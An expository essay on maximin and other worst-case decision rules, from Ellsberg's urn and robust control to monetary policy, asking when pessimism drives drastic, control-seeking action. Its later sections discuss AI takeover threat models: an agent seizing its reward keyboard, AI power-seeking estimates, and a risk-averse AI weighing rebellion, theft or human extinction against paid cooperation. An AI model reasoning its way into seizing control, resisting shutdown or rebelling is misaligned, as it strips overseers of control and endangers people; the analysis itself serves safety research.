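# Does planning for the worst case encourage drastic hedging, control-seeking and resource acquisition?

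## Planning for the worst case: terms and background

Maximin is a rule for choosing a plan when the agent does not know how its environment works. The agent lists the models of the environment that it cannot rule out, predicts how each plan would do under each model, and picks the plan whose worst result is best. Engineers use the rule to design controllers that keep working when the equations used to design them are slightly wrong. Economists use it to describe investors and central banks that distrust their own forecasts, and some AI researchers have proposed using it to make learning systems cautious.

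A maximin agent may avoid what it does not understand, but it may also try to get rid of it. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, built a theoretical learning agent around the maximin rule, and they write that the purpose of its pessimism is "to discourage novelty". If nobody has tried an action before, it probably leads to disaster in at least one of the models the agent considers, so the agent avoids it. But the agent's surroundings may also contain a machine it cannot predict, a rival, or a shortage it cannot rule out. These could be disastrous too, and the agent can sometimes remove the danger by switching off the machine, disarming the rival or stockpiling supplies. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, call it "misplaced wisdom" to think that acknowledging uncertainty should make decisions more passive, and Barlevy,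 in *Policymaking under uncertainty*, shows that worst-case rules for monetary policy can be either stronger or weaker than ordinary ones. The open question is when worst-case planning leads an agent to hold back and when it leads the agent to intervene.

### The rule and its imagined opponent

Write $M$ for the model set, meaning the models over which the agent takes the worst case, and $V(\pi,\nu)$ for the expected value of plan $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is true. The maximin plan solves

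$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in M} V(\pi,\nu).$$

For each plan, the inner part finds the model under which that plan does worst. The outer part picks the plan whose worst value is highest. The standard comparison is an expected-value agent, which would put a probability on each model and average each plan's value across the models.

$V$ is itself an average. If a bridge has a one-in-ten chance of collapsing under some model, a maximin agent weights the collapse by that probability when it calculates $V$ for that model. It takes the worst case only across models. How pessimistic the agent is therefore depends on which models $M$ contains, and if $M$ contains only one, the agent simply maximizes expected value.

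Theorists often picture the formula as a game. The agent picks a plan, then an opponent called nature sees the plan and picks the model in $M$ that hurts the agent most. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, describe this opponent as a "malevolent second agent" that helps the first one compute bounds on how badly a decision rule can perform. Nobody needs to believe that this opponent exists, although, as Cohen and Hutter remark, the resulting agent looks as though it believes in one.

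Nature moves second, so it can choose the model that is worst for the plan. Under fairly broad mathematical conditions, the order of moves does not matter, and then the maximin plan is also the best plan for an expected-value agent with a particular pessimistic belief, the "worst-case prior". Hansen and Sargent warn against reading too much into this belief. It is not a forecast, because it changes when the agent's goals or options change.

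Barlevy illustrates the rule with a problem that the mathematician Richard Bellman posed in 1956. A hiker walks one mile straight into a dense forest from a straight road, then loses his sense of direction. He cannot see the road until he reaches it. To minimise his expected walk, he would need to know the probability that the road lies in each direction, which he doesn't. Bellman proposed minimising the longest walk the hiker might need. The hiker could walk a mile in any direction and then follow the circle of radius one mile around his starting point, which takes at most $1+2\pi$, or about 7.28, miles. If he leaves the circle three quarters of the way round and walks straight on for a mile, the maximum falls to 6.71 miles. The best route, which John Isbell found in 1957, begins by overshooting the circle and takes at most about 6.40 miles.

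Critics object that Isbell's route is designed for the hiker's worst case. It omits shortcuts that would cover many of the road's possible locations quickly, because they lengthen the walk if the road is in the last place he looks. The reply is that preferring a route because it usually works, or works for many locations, presupposes probabilities the hiker lacks. The forest is also an unusually clear-cut case because geometry fixes the model set, whereas in most economic applications somebody has to choose it.

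### Wald, Ellsberg and multiple priors

The statistician Abraham Wald took the rule from the theory of two-player games and applied it to decisions in general. He worked with losses, so his version minimises the maximum loss and is called minimax. In a 1950 passage quoted by Barlevy, he defended it as "a reasonable solution of the decision problem" when a prior probability distribution does not exist or is unknown to the agent.

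Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, gave a reason to think that people treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones. His best-known example uses an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, report that experiments confirm the pattern he predicted. Offered $100 for naming the right colour, people typically prefer to bet on red over black. When they can bet on two colours at once, they typically prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse. Ellsberg still considered the behaviour "deliberate and orderly".

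In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a version of the maximin rule that explains these choices. Their agent has too little information to settle on one probability distribution, so it considers a set of them (multiple priors) and values each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set. This is the maximin formula above, with distributions as the models. Comparing only the worst outcome of each bet cannot explain the choices, because all four bets can lose and the worst outcome is always $0.

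Machina and Siniscalchi work through the urn example. Here $100 counts as 1 and $0 as 0, and the set holds every distribution that gives red a probability of 1/3. A bet on red is then worth 1/3 whatever the mix of black and yellow balls. A bet on black is worth 0, because in the worst case the urn has no black balls. "Black or yellow" is worth 2/3 whatever the mix, but "red or yellow" is worth only 1/3, because its worst case is sixty black balls and no yellow ones. The agent therefore evaluates different bets using different worst cases, and it prefers red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", as people typically do.

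Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms must behave as if it were maximising minimum expected utility over some set of priors. The axiom responsible for the pessimism, uncertainty aversion, amounts to a preference for hedging. In the urn example, a bet on black is worth 0 to this agent, and so is a bet on yellow. But an equal mixture of the two bets gives a 50 percent chance of the prize if the ball is either black or yellow, so it wins with probability 1/3 under every possible urn. The agent therefore strictly prefers the mixture to either bet alone.

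### Risk and ambiguity

An agent faces risk when it knows the probabilities of the possible outcomes but not which one will occur. It faces ambiguity when it cannot attach one probability to what may happen, either because it does not know how to weigh several models or because it suspects that all of them are flawed in ways it cannot name. *Risk and Model Uncertainty*, a set of QuantEcon lecture notes, distinguishes risk aversion, a dislike of gambles with known odds, from uncertainty aversion (more commonly called ambiguity aversion), a dislike of not knowing the odds.

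Suppose there are two urns, each holding 100 balls. One has 50 red and 50 black, and the other has red and black in unknown proportion. An agent can either take $40 for certain or draw a ball from one of the urns and win $100 if it is red and nothing if it is black.

An expected-utility agent whose utility is the square root of its money, and who sees no reason to favour either colour, treats both urns as even chances. It values either bet at $25, so it takes the $40. This agent is averse to risk but indifferent between the urns. A maximin agent that values money at face value and thinks any mix possible in the second urn has no aversion to risk. It values a bet on the first urn, whose mix is known, at $50 and a bet on the second at nothing. It therefore turns down the $40 to bet on the first urn, but would take even one cent over a bet on the second.

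### Softer versions of the rule

Maximin is the extreme form of ambiguity aversion. A single model can determine the decision if it is in the set, but has no effect if it falls just outside. Hansen and Sargent point out that considering only bad outcomes can produce extreme policies that do poorly in more normal conditions. Several milder rules are meant to avoid this. Ellsberg suggested valuing a bet by a weighted average of its value under the agent's best estimate and its value in the worst case, with more weight on the estimate when the agent is more confident in it.

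Robust control, the branch of engineering and economics that designs decision rules to perform acceptably under every model near a baseline, begins with that baseline model, the agent's single best guess. Hansen and colleagues surround it with a "cloud" of alternatives that a finite amount of data could hardly tell apart from it. Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, describes two ways to limit the cloud. The modeller can set a maximum distance from the baseline, which gives ordinary maximin over a bounded set, or can allow any model but charge nature for distance:

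$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu}\ \big[\,V(\pi,\nu) + \theta\, D(\nu)\,\big].$$

$D(\nu)$ is the distance of model $\nu$ from the baseline, usually measured by relative entropy, which roughly captures how easily data would distinguish the two. Nature minimizes the bracket, so the second term penalizes models far from the baseline. When $\theta$ is very large, nature chooses the baseline and the agent behaves like an expected-value agent. A smaller $\theta$ makes the agent more averse to ambiguity. The choice of $\theta$, or of the maximum distance, is somewhat arbitrary, but Barlevy mentions tuning it so that the agent ignores models that historical data would easily reject.

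Hansen and Sargent also apply the penalty to the weights that the agent gives to its models. Nature then shifts weight toward the models under which the plan does badly. In the 90-ball urn, suppose the agent considers only two compositions, one with no black balls and one with no yellow, and treats them as equally likely. When it bets on black with $\theta = 1$, nature raises the weight on the first composition from 0.50 to about 0.66. With $\theta = 0.1$, the weight rises above 0.99.

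The smooth model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, drops the imagined opponent. The agent holds a probability $\mu(\nu)$ for each model, but before averaging it passes each model's expected value through an increasing function $\varphi$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{\nu} \mu(\nu)\, \varphi\big(V(\pi,\nu)\big).$$

If $\varphi$ is a straight line, this is expected utility. If $\varphi$ is concave, a low value under one model lowers the agent's evaluation more than an equally high value under another raises it, so the agent is averse to ambiguity. Klibanoff and colleagues stress that their model separates how much ambiguity the agent perceives, represented by $\mu$, from how much it minds, represented by $\varphi$. In pure maximin, a single set represents both. Hansen and Sargent note that the two softer rules are closely related, since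 penalising changes of weight by relative entropy gives a special case of the smooth model.

The two-composition urn allows a direct comparison. A bet on red is as good as a known 1/3 chance of winning under every rule. The bet on black is worth less and less as the rule becomes more pessimistic:

| Rule | Known chance of winning that is as good as the bet on black |
|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.33 |
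| Penalty, $\theta = 1$ | 0.28 |
| Smooth, $\varphi$ a square root | 0.17 |
| Penalty, $\theta = 0.1$ | 0.07 |
| Maximin | 0 |

The remaining variant deals with long sequences of decisions. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of such problems, the agent is always in some state, and its action there yields a reward and a set of probabilities for the next state. A robust Markov decision process lets those transition probabilities be wrong by some tolerance. Cohen and Hutter credit Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) with constructing policies that have the best worst-case return within the tolerance. In the usual formulation nature chooses afresh for every state and action, so that the value of a state $s$ satisfies

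$$V(s) = \max_{a}\ \min_{p \in P(s,a)} \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s') \Big],$$

where $P(s,a)$ is the set of transition probabilities within the tolerance, $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$ discounts the future. The rule is still maximin, and what softens it is the narrow set. Cohen and Hutter object that this presupposes an agent that already knows roughly what every action does in every state, including the failure states it ought never to visit.

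### The behaviours at issue

Suppose a woman owns a grain mill downstream of a dam that somebody else operates. She does not know how the dam will behave in heavy rain.

Passivity means leaving the environment as it is. She might do nothing, keep to her usual routine, or defer to the dam's operator. Each of these is also a plan, with a worst case in which the mill floods. Hansen and Sargent similarly observe that waiting to learn more can do so much harm that it is prudent to act sooner.

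Moving the grain to the upper floor is self-insurance, spending that makes a loss smaller if it happens. Paying for repairs to the dam is self-protection, spending that makes the loss less likely. Taking over the sluice gates and locking the operator out is control-seeking, which limits how much nature or other agents can affect her outcomes. Resource acquisition is gathering money, stores, land or other means that would be useful under many different models. These categories overlap. For example, a cash reserve insures her against a flood, but she could also use it to buy the dam.

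An action is "drastic" if it is costly, hard to reverse or far from the status quo, though it need not be all three. Filling a granary to the roof is expensive, but the grain can be sold later. Blowing up a dam might take only a few barrels of powder, but nobody could undo it. Seizing a city's gates costs little and could be reversed the next day, but it is a large departure from the status quo.

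Pessimism encourages a drastic action only if a maximin agent takes it when an expected-value agent with the same options and baseline model would not, or takes more of it than that agent would. If a river floods every other spring, both agents will carry their grain upstairs, so pessimism doesn't explain the action.

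## Waiting, stockpiling or taking control: a worked comparison

A maximin agent takes a drastic step instead of waiting if the worst result of the step, after the agent has paid for it, is better than the worst result of waiting. Write $G(\nu)$ for what the step is worth under model $\nu$ before its cost $c$, and $W(\nu)$ for what waiting is worth. The agent acts when

$$\min_{\nu \in M} G(\nu) - c \;>\; \min_{\nu \in M} W(\nu).$$

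The two worst cases can come from different models, as they did for the bets on Ellsberg's urn. If the agent has options besides waiting, the step's worst case has to be better than theirs too.

### A farm on a river

Suppose a farmer's fields depend on a river that a landowner upstream may divert this year, and she must choose a plan before she finds out whether he will. If she waits, she earns 10 in an ordinary year but only 2 if he diverts the river. She could self-insure by storing water, which takes labour and land and leaves her with 7 in an ordinary year and 4 if he diverts it. Or she could seek control by building a dam above his intake and managing the flow herself. The dam is expensive, but it leaves her with 6 whatever he does.

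In the table below, the last column gives the maximin choice when the model set contains that row and every row above it.

| Model | Wait | Store water | Build the dam | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The river flows as usual | 10 | 7 | 6 | Wait |
| The landowner tries to divert it | 2 | 4 | 6 | Build |
| He tries, and the dam would burst | 2 | 4 | 0 | Store |
| He tries, the dam would burst and the store would leak | 2 | 1 | 0 | Wait |

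Based on the top two rows, an expected-value farmer who puts the chance of diversion at 10 percent values waiting at 9.2, storing at 6.7 and the dam at 6, so she waits. A maximin farmer compares the worst payoff in each column (2, 4 and 6), so she builds the dam.

If she cannot rule out that the dam would burst partway through the season, the dam's worst case drops to 0, and storing water, which still guarantees her 4, becomes the best plan. If she also cannot rule out a leaking store, storing guarantees her only 1. Waiting guarantees 2, so she waits, as the expected-value farmer did at the start.

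The expected-value farmer waits in every case. Waiting is still worth 9.2 no matter how she divides her 10 percent among the three models in which the landowner acts, and the new models only make the other plans worse.

Adding a model to the set can never raise a plan's worst case, but it can lower some plans' worst cases, and the maximin choice depends on which ones fall. Allowing for the threat from the landowner lowers the worst case of waiting most, so it pushes the farmer towards building the dam. Allowing for a burst dam lowers only the worst case of building the dam, so it can only push the farmer away from that plan.

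These swings are specific to maximin rather than a feature of caution in general. Barlevy describes an alternative that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 because he thought maximin too pessimistic. Under Savage's rule, the agent chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between a plan's payoff under some model and the best payoff any plan could have achieved under that model. With the top two rows, the largest regret is 4 for waiting, 4 for the dam and 3 for storing water, so the farmer stores water. Adding the burst dam and the leaking store changes none of these maximums, so she still stores water.

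If we add to the top two rows a flood that destroys the farm whatever the farmer does, every plan has a worst case of 0, and maximin gives her no reason to prefer one to another. But if the dam would save a shed worth 0.1 from the flood, she builds it, even when it would lower her payoff by far more than that in every ordinary year. Barlevy sees a "tail-wagging-the-dog aspect" in worst-case policies that depend on small differences like this one.

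### The price of control

The dam gives the farmer an ordinary harvest in any year, so it is worth 10 to her before subtracting its cost of 4. If her only alternative is to wait, the most she would pay for the dam depends on her decision rule.

A maximin farmer compares a guaranteed 10 from building with a worst case of 2 from waiting, so she would pay up to 8 to build, however unlikely diversion is. For an expected-value farmer who gives diversion a probability of $p$, waiting is worth $10 - 8p$, so she would pay at most $8p$. That is 0.8 if the probability is 10 percent and 0.08 if it is 1 percent. At the actual price of 4, she builds only if she thinks diversion is more likely than not. In that case both farmers build, so pessimism makes no difference.

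The option of storing water lowers the maximin farmer's price limit for the dam from 8 to 6, because storage already guarantees her an income of 4. At a price of 5.9 she still builds the dam, even though it raises her guaranteed income only from 4 to 4.1 and lowers her income in an ordinary year by 2.9.

Barlevy quotes a complaint by the economist Lars Svensson that "highly unlikely models can come to dominate the outcome" of robust control. The farmer can answer, as the hiker in the forest could, that she has no probabilities for judging a model unlikely. But her willingness to pay 8 for the dam depends on how she describes her ignorance. Suppose she has long records showing that landowners divert the river one year in ten. Diversion is then a known risk within a single model, waiting is worth 9.2, and she waits whether or not she uses maximin. If she knows only that the chance is between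 5 and 30 percent, she plans for 30 percent. Waiting is then worth 7.6, storing 6.1 and the dam 6, so she still waits, and she would pay at most 2.4 for the dam. She would pay up to 8 only if she could not rule out that diversion is certain.

Doubts about the dam also reduce the most a farmer would pay for it, and the drop is abrupt for a maximin farmer. In the model where the dam bursts, it waters the crops for part of the season and is worth 4 before its cost. A maximin farmer who takes this model seriously would pay at most 2 for the dam rather than wait, down from 8. An expected-value farmer who gives the model a probability of 1 percent, taken from the 10 percent she gives to diversion, would pay at most 0.74, down from 0.80.

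### Three conditions for drastic action

The farmer builds the dam because waiting has a bad worst case, the dam removes it, and none of the models in her set includes a comparably bad failure of the dam.

If her fields were watered by rain, the landowner could do nothing to her, and she would have no reason to build. Acting can also be the only source of danger. In one of Barlevy's monetary-policy problems, the policymaker faces the uncertain effect only when intervening, and does nothing if worried enough.

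Removing the bad case does not always require controlling its cause. In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) compare two people travelling to an airport by bus, only one of whom has money for a taxi if the bus breaks down. That traveller has more power in the sense that her plan survives more surprises, but she neither has nor needs control over the bus company. Levinstein and Rushing call this robust power and distinguish it from resource control power, the ability to allocate or withhold things that matter to humanity. They argue that a capable AI system with distant goals would seek robust power but might not seek resource control power.

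Suppose the farmer could instead plant a hardy crop that pays 7 in an ordinary year and 6.5 in a dry one. Its worst case is better than the dam's, so she plants it and leaves the river alone. A maximin agent chooses the highest guaranteed payoff, and whether that requires taking anything from others depends on its other options. Levinstein and Rushing make a similar point about AI. A system that depends on electricity and the internet, or needs people to do physical work for it, may find takeover a poor plan. They expect more aggressive measures if the system sees humans, or a rival AI that humans might build, as a real threat to its survival, or if it needs large amounts of a raw material that people also need. In those cases, it may have no harmless way to protect itself against the worst case. Their personal estimate of the chance that an advanced system would seek power in a way that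 threatens humanity's existence is 25 percent.

The third condition depends on how bad the failure would be. If a burst dam left the farmer with 3, she would still prefer building the dam to waiting, because a dry river with no dam leaves her with 2. She would prefer storing water to both. Doubt about a step makes a maximin agent wait only if the imagined failure, including the money already spent, is worse than the worst that can happen while it waits.

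### Doubting the world and trusting the dam

Imagine that the farmer has built dams for thirty years and has never met the landowner. She could reasonably consider many things he might do and no way her dam might fail. Each new fear about him lowers the worst case of waiting but leaves the dam's at 6. If she begins to suspect that he would poison the river and leave her with a loss of 5, she would pay up to 15 for a dam that stopped him. More pessimism of this kind never makes her more passive, because none of it applies to her own intervention. An agent is therefore dangerous when it doubts the world but trusts its own interventions. If it doubts those too, it may well wait, like the farmer in the last row of the table.

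Cohen and Hutter give an example from AI in which doubt about the intervention restrains the agent. An operator in Oxford rewards their learning agent by typing a number on a keyboard. Two models fit the agent's experience equally well. Under one, reward is whatever number the keyboard sends, so the agent would do best to seize the keyboard, and keeping it could require controlling all existing infrastructure. Under the other, reward measures how satisfied the operators are, and seizing the keyboard would earn very little. An expected-value agent would benefit from trying the seizure to find out which model is right. A maximin agent with both models in its set values the seizure at no more than its value under the satisfaction model, which is presumably low. Pleasing the operators earns high reward under both models, since satisfied operators also type high numbers.

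The satisfaction model plays the same role here as the burst dam. If the agent's set of models leaves it out, the agent fully trusts that seizing the keyboard will work. The argument also depends on ordinary good behaviour having a decent worst case. If the agent feared that somebody else would take the keyboard first, pleasing the operators might guarantee it nothing, and a small guaranteed gain could then be enough to make it seize the keyboard. Cohen and Hutter offer the argument as an informal motivation for pessimism and say they have not settled the matter.

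*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, works through a numerical example of a closely related problem, though it concerns risk aversion rather than maximin. It proposes training AI systems to value each extra dollar less than the one before, with utility $u(w) = 1 - e^{-0.01w}$ for wealth $w$ in dollars. Suppose such a system has goals its developers did not intend. It believes that a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of succeeding, and that its developers are 51 percent likely to pay it if it cooperates. An offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate, even if a successful rebellion would give it the whole universe.

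A cautious AI may choose to cooperate even when a takeover could prevent a catastrophe. In Forethought's example, the AI values blue paperclips and dislikes red ones, and there is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe that creates 2,000 red ones. A successful takeover would prevent the catastrophe, so rebelling cuts its probability to 10 percent. Cooperating leaves it at 20 percent, but if the AI has been paid, it can offset the harm by making 394 blue paperclips. Under its utility function, these remove about 98 percent of the harm. The chance of a catastrophe that is not offset is 9.8 percent if the AI cooperates and 10 percent if it rebels, so it cooperates.

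That margin is thin, and it depends on the AI doubting that a takeover would succeed. If the AI thinks a takeover has a 60 percent chance of success, rebelling lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8 percent, and no payment makes cooperation more attractive than rebelling. Forethought accepts that an AI nearly certain of success would rebel, and hopes to make deals with earlier systems that are less confident they would succeed.

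Control also appeals to a risk-averse AI because it makes the future less variable. Even a small purchase can unpredictably affect who is born and what they do, which in turn affects how many paperclips exist in the long run. An AI that ran the world would be less exposed to such effects. Forethought calculates that, at the original odds, this hardly changes the payment needed for cooperation. If a successful takeover would yield 1,000 paperclips, that payment rises from about 392.95 paperclips' worth to 393.18, however variable the future is. The increase is small because a failed rebellion leaves the AI facing the same variability, so an AI that takes failure seriously gains little by rebelling.

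A cautious agent can also commit small offences if it is confident they will succeed. Forethought compares cooperating, for a 51 percent chance of $394, with stealing $10, with a 99 percent chance of getting away with it. The AI described above cooperates, but one ten times as risk-averse would steal. Forethought also suggests that a risk-averse AI that cared only about human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to guard against a small risk of an even worse fate. Extinction limits how bad things can get, and an agent that looks only at the worst case and expects its plan to work would count that as an advantage.

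The size of the payment may not matter to a maximin AI. If the AI cannot rule out a model in which its developers never pay, the worst case of cooperating is that it works for nothing, and a larger offer does not improve that case. If it also cannot rule out a model in which takeover fails and the developers shut it down, it cooperates, provided it regards shutdown as worse than going unpaid. If it can rule out a failed takeover but not nonpayment, it takes over. To stop it, the developers would have to convince it that they will certainly pay or that a takeover might fail.

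## When worst-case policy acts harder and when it does nothing

Central banks raise and lower interest rates to keep inflation and output near their targets, without knowing exactly how the economy will respond. *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (Brainard, 1967) showed that a policymaker who is unsure of a policy's effect should use less of it. Over the following decades, economists came to treat gradual policy and cautious policy as nearly the same thing.

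Around the turn of the century, several economists replaced Brainard's probabilities with worst-case planning and mostly found that it called for stronger action, where Brainard had found caution. Sargent's (1999) comment on Ball's *Policy Rules for Open Economies*, Giannoni's *Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution?* (2002), and Onatski and Stock's *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model* (2002) all derived worst-case rules that moved interest rates more than ordinary rules did, although Onatski and Stock also found exceptions. Barlevy argued that worst-case planning is not inherently aggressive. He pointed out that Brainard's policymaker is uncertain about the effect of the policy itself, while Sargent and Giannoni had studied other kinds of uncertainty. When he applied worst-case planning to Brainard's own problem, he found that the planner acts more strongly than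 under certainty, more weakly, or not at all, depending on the numbers.

### Brainard's problem with and without probabilities

A policymaker wants some variable $y$, such as the gap between inflation and its target, to be zero. A shock $x$ pushes it up. Raising the interest rate by $r$ pushes it down by $(k+\varepsilon)\,r$, where $k$ is the policymaker's best estimate of the effect and $\varepsilon$ is the error in that estimate. A random disturbance $u$ with nothing to do with policy also moves it:

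$$y = x - (k+\varepsilon)\,r + u.$$

The loss is $y^2$, so missing the target by twice as much is four times as bad. If the policymaker knew that the effect was exactly $k$, it would set $r = x/k$ and cancel the shock. Brainard's policymaker knows only that $\varepsilon$ averages zero and has variance $\sigma^2$. The response that minimises its expected loss is

$$r = \frac{x}{k + \sigma^2/k}.$$

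With a shock of 1, an estimated effect of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the response is 0.8 instead of 1. A bigger response magnifies any error in the estimated effect, which makes the outcome more volatile. The policymaker therefore accepts missing the target on average in return for a steadier outcome. Uncertainty about $u$ doesn't change the response, because $u$ is just as volatile whether or not the policymaker intervenes. Barlevy notes that Brainard carefully limited his result to certain kinds of uncertainty, but that others have sometimes cited it as a general rule.

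The argument has some empirical support. Simple models tend to recommend much more forceful policy than central banks pursue. *Should central banks be more aggressive?*, a working paper from Sweden's central bank, used a less restricted model and allowed for uncertainty about its coefficients. The resulting interest-rate paths were very close to the US Federal Reserve's actual rates.

Barlevy's version takes the probabilities away. The policymaker knows only that $\varepsilon$ lies somewhere between a lower bound $\underline{\varepsilon}$ and an upper bound $\overline{\varepsilon}$, and it minimises the largest loss it could suffer. Its response is

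$$r = \frac{x}{k + (\underline{\varepsilon}+\overline{\varepsilon})/2} \quad \text{if } \underline{\varepsilon} > -k, \qquad r = 0 \quad \text{if } \underline{\varepsilon} < -k.$$

The condition $\underline{\varepsilon} > -k$ means the policymaker is sure of the direction in which its policy works. For any response, the largest loss then occurs when policy is either as weak or as strong as it could be. If one of these losses is larger, the policymaker can reduce it by adjusting $r$, so the best response makes them equal. This amounts to acting as if the effect were at the midpoint of its range.

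Suppose the shock is 1, the estimated effect is 1, and the error lies between −0.9 and 0.3. The true effect is then between 0.1 and 1.3, with a midpoint of 0.7, and the response that minimizes the worst-case loss is $1/0.7$, or 1.43. With this response, the policymaker misses its target by 0.86 at either end of the range, in opposite directions, for a loss of 0.73 (leaving out the constant contribution of $u$). A response of 1, which is right under certainty, would risk a loss of 0.81 if policy turned out to be weak, so the policymaker responds more strongly to guard against that case.

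If the lower bound falls to −1.1, the effect could be anywhere from −0.1 to 1.3, so raising interest rates might push inflation up. Any increase makes matters worse if the effect is −0.1, and any cut does so if it is 1.3. Doing nothing guarantees a loss of exactly 1, while every other response risks a larger loss, so the worst-case policy's response falls from 1.43 to 0.

The table compares this policymaker with one that minimises expected loss and treats every error within the range as equally likely.

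| Possible error in the estimated effect | Worst-case response | Expected-loss response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| −0.3 to 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| −0.9 to 0.9 | 1 | 0.79 |
| −0.9 to 0.3 | 1.43 | 1.15 |
| −1.1 to 0.3 | 0 | 1.15 |

The change that makes the worst-case policymaker stop responding barely alters the expected-loss policymaker's response. In every row where the policymaker doubts only the size of the effect, the worst-case response is larger than the expected-loss response, because the expected-loss policymaker cuts its response to limit volatility and the worst-case policymaker does not. Barlevy describes worst-case policy in this problem as a more extreme form of Brainard's weakening, which is accurate only once the direction of the effect is in doubt.

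The 1.43 figure also depends on an asymmetric range. Barlevy points out that if the policymaker estimates the range from past data with symmetric disturbances, errors in either direction should be equally hard to detect. The range would then be symmetric, and the worst-case response would be the same as under certainty.

### The jump at the threshold

When the lower bound is exactly −1, policy might have no effect at all. The loss would then be 1 whatever the policymaker does, so acting cannot improve the worst case. A response above 1.54 makes the worst case worse, because a highly effective policy would overshoot by more than the original shock. Every response from 0 to 1.54 has the same worst-case loss of 1.

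A tiny change in the bound breaks the tie. At −0.99 the best response is 1.53, and at −1.01 it is 0. With the bound at −1.01, a response of 1 would cancel the shock completely if the policymaker's best estimate is right, but would lead to a loss of 1.02 in the worst case. Doing nothing leads to a loss of 1 either way. The policymaker therefore gives up an excellent result under its baseline model to reduce its worst-case loss by 0.02.

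This problem prompted Barlevy's complaint about policies that depend on small differences between worst cases. He concedes that an extreme pessimist would be comfortable with the choice. But a central bank estimating the effect of interest rates could hardly tell a lower bound of −0.99 from one of −1.01, and here that difference determines whether the bank acts.

### When doing nothing offers no protection

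In Brainard's problem, a policymaker can avoid uncertainty about the effects of a policy by doing nothing, much as the farmer who feared a burst dam could avoid that danger by not building one. Sargent, Giannoni, and Onatski and Stock studied economies in which doing nothing gives less protection.

Sargent started from Laurence Ball's small model of an open economy, in which shocks are unrelated from one period to the next. He allowed the shocks to be correlated over time but kept Ball's account of how they pass through the economy. Under Ball's rule, the central bank raises the interest rate by 1.04 points for each point of excess output and by 0.82 for each point of a long-run measure of inflation. At the strongest concern for robustness that Sargent tried, these responses rose to 1.55 and 2.08, and he remarked that caution does not translate into "doing less". The bank responds more strongly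 because the most harmful shocks are larger and longer-lasting than Ball's model implies, so it reacts to every shock as if it might persist.

Sargent's stronger rule reduces the maximum amplification of any pattern of shocks from 3.13 to 2.22. But if Ball's model is right, it also raises a measure of ordinary volatility from 1.57 to 1.97.

Barlevy reduces the idea to one equation. A fraction $\rho$ of each period's shock carries over into the next. The policymaker sees last period's shock, $x_{t-1}$, and must respond with $a\,x_{t-1}$ before it sees the new one. It knows exactly what its policy does but not how persistent the shocks are, and it has to choose $a$ once and for all. Apart from a part that no policy can avoid, its average loss is proportional to

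$$\frac{(\rho-a)^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

Suppose $\rho$ lies between 0.1 and 0.9. A policymaker that knew $\rho$ was 0.5 would choose $a=0.5$. That choice is off by 0.4 at either end of the range, but the loss is 0.84 if $\rho$ is 0.9, where shocks linger and build up, and only 0.16 if $\rho$ is 0.1. A worst-case policymaker equalizes the losses at 0.31 by raising $a$ to 0.66.

Pessimism explains little of this. An expected-loss policymaker who considers every value of $\rho$ in the range equally likely would choose 0.60. One who considers only 0.1 and 0.9 possible, and equally likely, would choose 0.77, a stronger response than the worst-case policymaker's. Underreacting to a persistent shock causes a larger loss than overreacting to a brief one, and this affects the choice under both decision rules. Barlevy draws the same conclusion in general terms. In his later survey, he lists Gregory Chow,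 Roger Craine and Ulf Söderström as having found that uncertainty can make the policy response stronger even when the policymaker knows the probabilities.

In *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence*, Brandao-Marques, Meeks and Nguyen (2024) estimated a model of the euro area and derived a robust interest-rate path for the European Central Bank. They found that policymakers who are very unsure how wages, profits and prices respond to shocks should raise rates earlier than if they fully understood those dynamics, as insurance against persistent inflation.

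### Uncertain trade-offs

A policymaker with two goals may not know how much of one it must sacrifice for the other. In Barlevy's simplified version of Giannoni's problem, inflation $\pi$ and the output gap $y$ (the gap between actual output and its normal level) satisfy $\pi = \lambda y + x$. The policymaker wants both at zero, but the shock $x$ makes that impossible. The policymaker chooses inflation before it learns $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is small, lowering inflation requires a large fall in output, so the worst case is always the smallest possible $\lambda$.

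With equal weight on the two goals and a shock of 1, a policymaker that knows $\lambda$ is 1 lets inflation rise by 0.5 and output fall by 0.5. If $\lambda$ could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, the worst-case policymaker lets inflation rise by 0.8, while an expected-loss policymaker that treats every value as equally likely lets it rise by only 0.57. Economists call the worst-case policy aggressive because it protects output more firmly. It also tolerates more inflation, so someone who watched only inflation would call it passive.

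In Giannoni's full model, the competing goal is a stable interest rate. Output and inflation are disturbed only when the real interest rate differs from the "natural" rate, at which output would be at its normal level. Shocks move the natural rate. The central bank could cancel their effects by moving its own rate to match, but it dislikes volatile interest rates, so it adjusts only partly. It does not know how strongly spending reacts to the remaining difference, or how strongly prices then react to spending.

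In Brainard's problem, the uncertain number multiplies the policy, so the policymaker can eliminate its effect by doing nothing. In Giannoni's problem, the uncertain numbers multiply the gap between the actual and natural real rates, so the central bank can eliminate their effect only by closing that gap, which means moving its rate more.

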